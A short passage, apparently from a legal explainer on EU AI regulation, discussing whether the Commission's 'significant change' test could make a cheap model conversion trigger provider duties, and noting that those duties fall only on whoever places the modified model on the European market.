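The Commission's underlying test, whether the model's capabilities have changed significantly, suits conversion better than the one-third figure, which is only an indication. The Commission could therefore in principle treat a cheap conversion as a significant change, although its FAQ suggests it does not plan to. Even if it did, the duties would apply only to those who put the modified model on the European market, not to someone who converted a model at home for private use.
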